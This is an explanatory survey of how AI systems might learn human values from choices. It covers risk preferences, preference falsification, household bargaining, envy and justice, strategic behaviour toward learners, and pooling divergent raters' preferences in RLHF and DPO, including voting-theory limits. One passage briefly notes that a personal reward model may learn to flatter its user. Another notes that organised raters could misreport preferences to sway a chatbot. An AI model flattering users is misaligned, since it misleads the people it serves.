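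Language models can also misjudge people's willingness to take risks. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of real participants and asked the models to predict those people's choices between lotteries. Both predicted more caution than the participants showed, though o1-mini came closer. Their predictions were worse in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

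The evidence on 2026 models is less direct, because it concerns the models' own choices about gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose a gamble over a guaranteed sum 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, and 3% of the time when it had the lower. The figures were 97% and 6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 97% and 9% for Grok 4.3. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that a simple four-parameter formula predicted reasoning models' choices almost perfectly, but fitted people's choices less closely.

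These results do not settle whether newer models overestimate human rationality, because a model can follow expected value in its own choices and still predict correctly that people don't. There is some reason to suspect that they do, because when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the choices itself, its answers followed expected value almost as closely as its predictions about people had.

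Developers could also train a model on records of what people actually chose. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model trained on such records predicted people's gambles about as well as specialised models did. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trains models to explain people's choices in words. One of its examples is a choice between a certain $27 and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92, which averages $31.70. If most people took the $27, a well-trained model could learn to predict that. Developers would still need a normative assumption to decide whether those people had misjudged the gamble or were happy to give up an average of $4.70 for certainty.

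## How other people change what a person does

A good deal of behaviour depends on what other people want, but models of human error explain what a person does only by her own wants and mistakes. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Stuart Russell described an employee who would rather be at home drinking beer and watching football, but goes to work because his employer pays him. A learner that watched him at his desk all week and didn't know about his wages might conclude that he works because he enjoys it.

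Wages are easy to add to a model because someone writes them down. A man's fear of his neighbours' disapproval is much harder to observe, and so is an agreement he and his wife made years ago about who decides what.

### Saying and doing what is safe

People sometimes express a preference in public that differs from the one they hold in private, which the economist Timur Kuran calls **preference falsification**. It resembles masking an emotion, except that the person misrepresents an opinion. Kuran (1989) used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

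In Kuran's model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, weighing reputation and integrity. Reputation matters because people reward those who agree with them, and a bigger side can offer bigger rewards. Integrity matters because people dislike misrepresenting their private views, and dislike it more the further they stray from them. Nobody considers which side would govern better when choosing a side, because one person's stance has almost no effect on who wins.

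Each person therefore has a threshold, which is the share of the public that must back the opposition before she backs it too. Granovetter (1978) had applied the same concept to riots, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. In Kuran's model, the people who dislike the government most have the lowest thresholds.

A small example with invented numbers shows what can follow. Let x be a person's private view, from 0 (keep the government) to 1 (replace it), and let S be the share of people she expects to back the opposition. Suppose that backing the opposition is worth S + 0.9x to her and backing the government is worth (1 − S) + 0.9(1 − x). She will switch to the opposition when

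S > 0.95 − 0.9x.

A hypothetical country has ten groups of equal size, with private views of 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Seven of the ten would vote against the government in a secret ballot. The groups' thresholds run from 5% for the angriest to 77% for the most loyal.

| Share that people expect to back the opposition | Share that then backs it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% |
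| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

As long as everyone expects no opposition, there is none, and the government has unanimous public support. If people hear a rumour that the opposition is at 10%, only the angriest group protests. If the rumour is 20%, three groups protest. People then see that the true figure is 30%, so a fourth group joins, and so on. Although nobody's private view changes, eventually everyone publicly backs the opposition, including the three groups that privately prefer the old government.

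A learner that assumed public behaviour showed people's real views would infer that everyone supported the government before the rumour and that everyone had changed their mind after it. Both inferences would be wrong, and watching more people would not correct them.

The model is hard to test because nobody can observe thresholds in advance, and some set of thresholds would fit almost any outcome, whether a regime suddenly collapses or survives. *When do institutions suddenly collapse*, which tested the theory with computer simulations, calls Kuran's version "incompletely specified". It is easier to check that public and private opinion can differ a great deal, which is the part of the model that matters most for value learning.

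### Measuring the gap

In a list experiment, people can reveal an opinion without stating it. Researchers give half the participants a list of, say, three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 1.60 statements on average and the second with 2.13, about 53% of people must agree with the sensitive one.

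According to LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022), 68% of Russian respondents said they personally supported the war in Ukraine when asked directly, but a list experiment put support at 53%. If nobody falsely claimed to oppose the war, someone who said she supported it had a 78% chance of meaning it (0.53/0.68). The method doesn't show which respondents were pretending, so a system trying to serve one respondent could only lower its confidence in her answer.

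Some of the 15-point gap may come from the method. Researchers writing for PONARS Eurasia gave Russians a list of foreign leaders in which the added name was Fidel Castro, assuming that nobody in Russia had a reason to lie about him. His support still came out nine points lower with the list than with a direct question, perhaps because people undercount when a list is longer. If the same thing happened with the war, only about six points of the gap would be left. But some frightened respondents may not have trusted the list either.

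Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, offer evidence that what someone believes other people think changes what he does. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same neighbourhood. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group had agreed.

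The researchers then told half the men the true figure for their group. Every man had to choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. The study was too small to tell whether more of the informed men's wives had found one.

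In a national survey, Bursztyn and his colleagues found 82% support for women working when they asked directly and 80% when they used a list experiment, which suggests that the men were not just telling researchers what sounded modern. The effect of the information given to the men in Riyadh seems to have come mostly from correcting their beliefs about their neighbours, because it was just as large among men who had approved of women working from the start. The information may also have changed some men's own opinions, which the researchers did not ask about again afterwards.

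A second experiment involved about 300 women who were looking for survey work. They could make calls from home or do interviews in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls, but the share was 15 percentage points higher among women who had first read that most young married men approved of women working outside the home. A learner that had observed only the women who hadn't read this would have inferred that more than four in five of them preferred to work at home. That was probably true of many of them, since about two-thirds of the women who read about the men's views still chose to work at home.

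### What a couple's shopping reveals

Two people who live together also influence each other openly, by bargaining. Economists used to treat a household as if it were a single person with one utility function. As Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, note, one can object that this departs from the principle of starting from individuals. The **collective household model**, which Pierre-André Chiappori developed, gives each partner a separate utility function and assumes that the couple act as if they were maximising

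μ × u(her) + (1 − μ) × u(him),

where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents her bargaining power. The model does not say how they reach a decision. It assumes only that the result is efficient, meaning that no other arrangement would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

Suppose three couples each have £100 a week for cake and fruit. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that everyone has a logarithmic utility function, so each person spends a fixed fraction of their own money on cake. This also makes μ the fraction of the couple's money that goes to her.

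| Couple | μ | Her cake and fruit | His cake and fruit | On the receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves cake, he loves fruit, equal power | 0.5 | £40 and £10 | £10 and £40 | £50 and £50 |
| She mildly prefers cake, he loves fruit, she has more power | 0.75 | £45 and £30 | £5 and £20 | £50 and £50 |
| Neither has a favourite, equal power | 0.5 | £25 and £25 | £25 and £25 | £50 and £50 |

All three receipts are the same, and they will still match if the price of fruit doubles or every couple gets a pay rise, because each person keeps spending the same fraction on cake. As long as μ is fixed, years of receipts will not distinguish the couples. But a robot choosing a birthday present for the wife would need to know which household it was in.

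Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) prove in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* that a learner cannot recover individual preferences from joint purchases in the general version of the model. They also show that a learner generally can recover them if, for each member of the group, there is at least one good that the member does not consume.

For example, suppose only she takes cello lessons and only he goes to football matches. The price of football tickets doesn't directly affect her. If it rises and she takes fewer lessons, she must be getting less of the household's money. By tracking such changes as prices and income vary, an observer can work out how the couple divide their money, and then what each of them does with it.

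The result holds only "generally", and the simple couples above are one exception. If μ never changes and a household spends 30% of its budget on cello lessons, we can't tell from the receipts whether the woman controls half the money and spends 60% of her share on lessons, or controls three-quarters and spends 40%.

A change in bargaining power can help here. Economists use the term **distribution factor** for anything that affects a household's choices only by shifting power within it. *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) analyses what such factors reveal. Suppose that in each couple the wife gets a raise and the husband takes an equal pay cut, so the total is still £100 but μ rises by 0.1. The first couple now spend £56 on cake, the second £54 and the third still £50. The learner can infer that the first two wives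 like cake more than their husbands do, but it needs the size of the change in μ to work out how much more. A third option is to record who eats what.

All this assumes that the couple have struck an efficient bargain, but it may be impossible to tell from their spending whether they have. In *The Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households*, Chiappori and Naidoo looked at how spending varies with income and distribution factors. They found that the collective model, which assumes an efficient bargain, also fits any pattern a household could produce if its members did not cooperate at all. A system could therefore fit the model perfectly to a couple who don't cooperate.

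Even a correct estimate of μ only shows how much say each partner has. If he controls the money and she is afraid to object, μ will be low. A household robot that learned from their past shopping would predict their purchases very accurately, but it would keep giving her wishes little weight.

### Wanting things for and against other people

People also care how others fare, even when there is no pressure or bargain involved. A mother who gives her son the last slice of cake every evening may like cake very much, but a learner that considers only what she eats will infer that she doesn't like it.

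Russell sets out a simple model of such wants in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Let w(A) be how well Alice's own life is going and w(B) how well Bob's is. If Alice cares about Bob, her overall utility is

w(A) + c × w(B),

where c is positive if she is altruistic, zero if she is indifferent, and negative if she is malicious and prefers him to suffer. Envy is different, because it depends on a comparison. An envious Alice loses e for each unit by which Bob is ahead of her, which gives

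w(A) + c × w(B) − e × [w(B) − w(A)] = (1 + e) × w(A) + (c − e) × w(B).

Russell points out that envy works just like malice, since it lowers the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare and can make that weight negative. He treats pride in being ahead of others the same way.

This creates another identification problem. Suppose c is 0.2 and e is 0.3, so that Alice is fond of Bob but envies him more. Her utility is 1.3 × w(A) − 0.1 × w(B). Dividing by 1.3 doesn't change her choices, and gives w(A) − 0.077 × w(B), the utility of someone who feels no envy but slightly wishes Bob harm. Under this model, the two behave identically. But a system that removed Alice's envy would conclude that she wants Bob to do well, while a system that removed her supposed malice would conclude that she doesn't care how he does.

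In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism in which society should satisfy people's preferences, except antisocial ones, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our obligation to help other people rests on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help her hurt another out of spite. He still counted a person with such preferences as a member of the moral community.

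Russell quotes this argument with approval, and thinks designers could cautiously build machines that give no weight to malice. Envy and pride are much harder to leave out, because they are involved in so much of what people strive for. Some goods, such as first prize or the best house in the street, are valuable largely because other people don't have them. A machine that gave no weight to wants of this kind would ignore a large part of many people's ambitions.

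A harder problem is recognising an antisocial preference. Suppose a manager gives his nephew a £5,000 bonus for work he didn't do. A colleague spends a weekend writing a complaint, although she won't get any of the money if the firm takes it back. In Russell's model she has given up some of her own welfare to reduce someone else's, so c − e must be negative. Under Harsanyi's rule, a machine would then disregard her wish. But she may be acting from a sense of justice, in which case the machine would be dismissing a legitimate complaint as spite. Harsanyi's list adds to the problem by including resentment, which people also commonly feel when someone has wronged them.

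One could try to separate the two motives by changing the facts.

| Change to the case | If she is envious | If she objects to the unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| The nephew earned the bonus | She still minds | She no longer minds |
| She gets the undeserved bonus herself | She is happy to keep it | She is uneasy about it |
| The same thing happens to strangers at another firm | She doesn't care | She thinks it is wrong |

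Some experimental evidence supports treating these as distinct motives. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Sally Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, found that people would accept less when they believed a random device had chosen the split than when they believed a self-interested person had. If they cared only about how much the other player got, the source of the offer would not matter.

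A machine will rarely see the same woman in all these situations. It could ask her, but envy is embarrassing and a concern for justice is respectable, so she has a reason for preference falsification. She may also sincerely misjudge herself, or be moved by both envy and a concern for justice. The tests also depend on knowing what counts as earning a bonus, and her behaviour can't settle people's disagreement about that. The firm's AI system might do better to leave her motives alone and check whether the bonus broke the rules. That would work in this case, but not in one where she thinks the rules themselves are unfair.

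### Acting for the learner's benefit

People adapt their behaviour to what neighbours, partners and rivals want. A person who knows that a system is learning from her can also adapt her behaviour to the system. Factory workers, for example, have long slowed down when a manager timed them, because he might raise the quota if they worked fast. The manager would then infer that the job takes longer than it does.

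*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested for similar behaviour with a music player that recommended songs. Participants told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons nearly twice as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. The extra presses were not dishonest, and may only have been attempts to be helpful. But nearly half the participants also said that they adapted to algorithms in everyday life, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many of them.

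A hypothetical film service shows how this could mislead a learner. A woman wants to watch thrillers and comedies in the ratio 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The service exaggerates the preferences it learns, so if she picks thrillers 1.5 times as often as comedies, it shows her 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as many, and thrillers make up 77% of her recommendations. To get the 60% she wants, she has to lower her share of thriller picks to 53%. From those choices, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model with β set to 1 will infer a reward gap of 0.14 between thrillers and comedies, instead of the 0.41 it would have inferred if she had picked thrillers 60% of the time.

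If the learner accounted for what she was doing, it could multiply its estimate by three and recover the right answer. But it would have to model what she believes about the service, and her beliefs may be wrong. Someone who thinks the service counts only her ratings will steer it with her ratings and watch whatever she likes.

Another example in *Human Compatible* shows that strategic behaviour can also help a learner. Harriet, the woman with the hotel room, values a paperclip at 52 cents and a staple at 48. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot that doesn't know her tastes watches her, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

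If Harriet considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth $1.04, instead of one of each, worth $1.00. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, for a total of $47.84. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 4 cents, but a robot that understands this signal makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. Making one of each is her best choice whenever she values a paperclip at between about 44.6 and 55.4 cents.

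This only works if the robot expects her to be teaching. A robot that assumed she was working for herself would see her choice of one of each as a slip, or as a sign that she values the two exactly equally. A robot that expects a lesson may make the opposite mistake and find one in the behaviour of someone who has forgotten the robot is there. Harriet also has no reason to mislead the robot, because they share a goal. The factory worker has a reason to mislead his manager, who will use what he learns to make him work harder for the same pay.

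## Combining the choices of people who disagree

Fitting one reward function to many raters' comparisons works well when the raters want the same thing, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If they want different things, the learned reward may not match what any of them wants, and this mismatch may not be visible in the pooled data.

### Treating a crowd as one person

Suppose three people rank three chatbot answers. Mia's order is A, B, C; Leo's is B, C, A; and Noor's is C, A, B. Each of them is consistent. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so their pooled preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem with majority voting in 1785.

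A learner using the Boltzmann model treats this cycle like the one with the three cakes. It gives all three answers the same reward and predicts that either answer in a pair has a 50% chance of being chosen. Without names, the choices show the same pattern as those of the woman whose ranking of the cakes changed from day to day. A developer who recorded who made each choice could tell the two cases apart, because Mia never contradicts herself.

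Pooling choices can also hide how much people care. Suppose 55% of raters get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0.9 from answer B, while the other 45% get 0 from A and 1 from B. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 55% of comparisons and the learner gives it a reward 0.20 higher than B's. Yet the average utility is 0.55 for A and 0.945 for B, because choosing A over B gives each person in the majority only 0.1 more utility and each person in the minority 1 less.

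Comparisons don't put different people's utilities on the same scale, just as purchases could not show whether the cake buyer or her flatmate wanted cake more. One could object that nobody can put them on the same scale, and that 55% of people did prefer A. But refusing to compare strengths at all would treat a mild annoyance to one person as equal to a serious loss to another.

The example also requires people to choose very reliably. If they make Boltzmann errors with β = 1, the majority picks A only 52% of the time, because 1 and 0.9 are so close, while the minority picks B 73% of the time. B then wins 59% of comparisons overall. A comes out ahead only if β is above about 23, when the majority picks A about 91% of the time. Raters' choices therefore reveal how strongly they feel only when they make some errors.

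Suppose half the people in a polarised crowd rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while a scattered crowd is spread evenly over all six possible rankings. Both crowds split 50–50 on every pair, so a learner gives all three answers the same reward in both cases. But B is everyone's second choice in the polarised crowd and the last choice of a third of the scattered crowd.

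Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that if each person compares only one pair, even infinitely many people may not be enough to reveal what the crowd wants. In their proof, half the people have certain tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite tastes. If one half chooses option A 80% of the time, for example, the other half chooses it 20% of the time, so the average is 50% whatever the tastes are.

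Their remedy is to ask each person to pick the best of three answers. In the polarised crowd, A and C would each get half the votes and B none, while in the scattered crowd each would get a third. They draw on an earlier theorem from econometrics, which shows that such choices can reveal the full distribution of tastes if rewards are weighted sums of known features and the options vary enough. Asking each person about two pairs would also separate these particular crowds, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the polarised crowd, but only a third do in the scattered one.

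### What the pooled reward measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term **hidden context** for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the rater is. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly benefits most users but deprives poorer students of information they may need to afford a degree.

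Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the learned reward puts the answers in the same order as their **Borda count**, a measure from voting theory. This is the probability that an answer wins a comparison, averaged over the answers it could face. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
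|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest reward because it always beats C.

The learned reward does rank answers by average utility if people's differences act like random noise with the same spread for every answer. Pell Grants don't meet this condition, because they matter a great deal to a few people and very little to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when people always pick the answer they prefer, no method can guarantee a ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

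An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it faces. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how sensitive this can make the result. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but similar conclusions apply to RLHF. In one example, two groups of equal size rate three answers, with Boltzmann errors:

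| Answer | Reward to one group | Reward to the other group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Z makes up 2% of the answers that raters see, and X and Y share the rest equally, DPO ranks Y first, as the averages do. If Z makes up 4%, DPO ranks X first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Y beats X in only 50.2% of comparisons, while X beats Z in 57% and Y beats Z in 52%, so showing Z slightly more often lets X's larger margin over Z outweigh Y's lead over X. Collecting more ratings would not correct the ranking.

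In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either. DPO therefore favours a length that nobody strongly wants. Shirali and colleagues present this as a flaw, but some people might choose it deliberately, because a medium summary is worth something to everyone while a long one is worth nothing to two-thirds of people.

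### How much average utility a learner can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by **distortion**, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. In the example of the 55% majority, the ratio is 0.945/0.55, or about 1.7.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that people make Boltzmann errors and that the learner has unlimited comparisons. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

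(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The proof uses a crowd whose comparisons give no information about which answer is best. Suppose β is 5, and about 9% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 91% get nothing from the special answer and 0.04 from each of the others. The minority almost always picks the special answer, the majority leans slightly against it, and everyone is indifferent among the rest, so choices between any two answers split 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.092, compared with 0.036 for each of the others, but a learner could find it only by luck.

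Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. The table gives Gölz and colleagues' bounds when RLHF has no penalty for moving away from the original model.

| β | Best guarantee possible for any method | Upper limit on RLHF's distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

In practice, developers use such a penalty, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, so if nearly all comparisons involve an answer that the final model can hardly ever give, the reward model may rank the remaining answers in the wrong order. If some pairs of answers appear together more often than others, the distortion may have no limit.

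The Nash approach, which looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty. But if people chose perfectly, it would still choose A in the 55% majority example, because A wins most comparisons. All these figures describe worst cases, so they don't measure how much average utility today's chatbots lose.

### What voting theory rules out

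Two theorems limit what developers could find if they looked for a better voting rule than the Borda count, which RLHF uses.

The economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951. It concerns rules that turn the rankings of a finite number of people into one overall ranking of three or more options. Suppose a rule meets these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings, and the overall ranking is always complete and transitive.
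- If everyone prefers x to y, the overall ranking puts x above y.
- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that such a rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that whenever one particular person strictly prefers x to y, the overall ranking puts x above y, whatever anyone else wants.

Most of these premises apply to a reward model. It has to rank far more than three answers, and it gives each one a score, so its ranking is always complete and transitive. Developers can't know in advance which combinations of preferences raters will have. If raters compare every pair equally often and always pick the answer they prefer, the Borda count also respects unanimous preferences. A learner that treats all raters alike has no dictator, so it must violate independence. In the crowd that splits 60–40, B ranks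 above A only because C is among the options.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if people's preferences are restricted in certain ways. For example, suppose everyone has an ideal length for a summary and, of any two lengths on the same side of that ideal, prefers the closer one. Majority voting then never produces a cycle. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, whereas numerical ratings and Boltzmann errors can reveal how strongly people feel. But Amartya Sen showed that numerical utilities don't avoid the problem unless they are comparable between people.

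Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the other theorem in the 1970s. It concerns rules that pick a single winner from people's strict rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, and nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always the same person's favourite among the options that can win.

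In the 60–40 crowd, A's supporters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If more than a third of them claim to prefer C to B, B will win fewer than 80% of its comparisons with C, so its average will fall below 60% and A will get the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators in RLHF have this kind of incentive to misreport.

Some of this theorem's premises fit chatbots less well. A chatbot can choose among answers at random, and a system that followed one randomly chosen rater would give nobody a reason to lie, although its answers would often differ from what most people want. Many raters are paid contractors who may not care how the chatbot turns out. The theorem shows only that someone could gain by lying in some situation, and one rater among thousands has little influence. An organised group that wanted to change what a chatbot says about an election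 would be a more serious threat.

### How much people disagree about chatbots

PRISM, the dataset in which many annotators contradicted their own earlier ratings, also provides evidence of disagreement between people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked participants to discuss controversial subjects and their values in some of the conversations, so the data probably contain more disagreement than ordinary use would.

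Participants generally agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values. The average rating was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

At the start of each conversation, participants rated replies from up to four models. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone, but this figure alone doesn't show that people have different tastes. Participants wrote their own prompts, and even the best model won't give the best reply to every prompt, so people with identical tastes could produce the same result.

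Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since rankings based on 100 people varied a lot from sample to sample. Kirk and colleagues also report that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was the same. In one group of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked whether God exists.

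The choice of raters affected who benefited. In a simulation, 100 people chose a model for everyone. When all 100 were white, their choice suited the US sample as a whole slightly better than the choice of a representative 100, but it suited non-white participants less well. A developer that measured only average satisfaction would have missed the worse result for non-white participants.

Political groups can also differ enough to affect the learned ranking. Shirali and colleagues analysed a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle. They treated the four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as options and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each. The Borda count put the third answer first, although it was the second or third choice of each group. The average reward put "not at all likely"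 first. A chatbot couldn't give an answer about its own plans to buy a car, so the analysis mainly shows that the two methods can disagree on realistic numbers.

### Whether raters are answering the same question

Some disagreement may have little to do with values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis that linked disagreements in preference data to vague tasks, differences in style and chatbots' refusals to answer. For example, two raters with the same values may prefer different summaries if the request didn't specify a length. On this view, developers should ask clearer questions before they build elaborate models of conflicting values.

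Saravanan and colleagues analyse what it would take to find out why raters split evenly between two answers. Everyone may be choosing at random, half the raters may always prefer one answer and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but the form makes them pick one. Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish these explanations. Asking the same people again shows whether they have lasting preferences, and adding a "no preference" button shows how many would rather not choose.

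They define a measure of lasting disagreement, τ, which runs from 0 to 1, and prove that

P(two different people disagree) − P(one person disagrees with herself) = τ/2.

Suppose two raters disagree 50% of the time. If a rater who sees the question again changes her answer only 10% of the time, τ is 0.8 and most of the disagreement is lasting. If she changes it 50% of the time, τ is 0.

Measuring this precisely could take a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure of classifying one question correctly, and the true values are at least 0.2 away from the cut-offs. The paper's guarantee requires about 3,800 repeated pairs of answers and about 15,000 anonymous ones. These figures are cautious, and the method did well in simulations with at most 64 repeated pairs per question. But those simulations followed the paper's own assumptions, so they don't show how well the method would work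 with real raters.

Asking raters the same question repeatedly also can't distinguish a lasting difference in values from a lasting difference in interpretation, such as when an annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". To tell them apart, a developer would have to ask raters what they thought the question meant, or reword it and see whether they still disagreed. Rewording might resolve many disagreements about how long a summary should be, but it is unlikely to resolve those between religious and non-religious people about God.

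### Ways of learning from a divided crowd

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single score. Their method can detect an answer that people disagree about because how often such an answer wins depends less on which answer it is compared with. For example, an answer that half of people love and half hate will win about half its comparisons against both good answers and bad ones.

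One test of the method used data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the learner didn't know which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on these data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A model that learned a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the very bottom of that range, did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without this caution, the same model preferred the harmful response 32% of the time, so learning a range did not help by itself. A system this cautious may also avoid answers that some people dislike, even when others value them highly.

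**Modelling groups** goes further by estimating who disagrees with whom. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a language model, one for each group. Their method uses each rater's choices to calculate how likely she is to belong to each group. It then retrains each copy, giving more weight to the raters who probably belong to its group, and repeats both steps. This requires training several models, and the developer has to choose the number of groups.

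Because a chatbot may not know which group a new user belongs to, Chidambaram and colleagues also combine the copies into one model that minimises the largest regret of any group. In the example of the 55% majority, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the original model, the combined model would choose B 91% of the time, and each group's expected regret would be about 0.09. Group sizes make no difference, so the result would be the same if only 1% of people strongly preferred B. This protects small minorities but also gives a lot of influence to a small group with extreme or malicious preferences.

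Comparing groups' rewards is also difficult because adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would not change its choices but could change which group seems worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only rules that avoid this problem among those that combine the groups' rewards for each answer separately. Regret also avoids it, because the added constant cancels out. Neither approach solves the problem with β, so a group of careful raters may still seem to care more than a group of careless ones.

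**Personal models** learn a separate reward function for each person, which avoids combining preferences. Shirali and colleagues show why a developer might need them even to train a single shared model. They prove that a DPO-style method is guaranteed to find the best average policy only if it discards comparisons on which groups disagree. Individual reward models would let the developer use those comparisons, but training and storing them takes far more computing resources. A new user will have given too few ratings for a reliable model, and a model trained on her immediate reactions may learn to flatter her. Personal models also can't settle decisions that affect several people, such as whether two flatmates should have cake in the house.

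**Explicit social choice** means choosing a voting rule openly instead of getting the Borda count by default. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, argued for this in *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), which Chidambaram and colleagues cite in support of using social choice theory in RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests several rules that designers could build into DPO, including maximal lotteries, the voting rule behind the Nash approach. People can debate a rule they know about. But Arrow's theorem still applies, and someone still has to decide who votes and whether strong preferences should count for more. Those decisions are normative assumptions about a group, much like the assumptions a learner needs about one person's mistakes.

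**Learning several value systems** is meant to explain why people disagree. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) give each value its own reward function and describe each group by how much weight it places on each value. Suppose a blunt answer scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness, and a gentle one scores 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who puts 70% of the weight on honesty and 30% on kindness prefers the blunt answer, by 0.72 to 0.59. Someone with the opposite weights prefers the gentle one, by 0.71 to 0.48. A system that learned these scores and weights could explain to both people why they disagree.

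The extra detail takes more work from raters, who have to say which option they prefer overall and which is better by each value, so a system with ten values needs eleven judgements per pair. The method also needs more data for new people than some alternatives do, and the researchers tested it only in simulated worlds. In a companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learned individual agents' weights in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a route through a city. The weights were harder to learn in the route task because the values were correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver's choices reveal little about whether she cares more about time or money.

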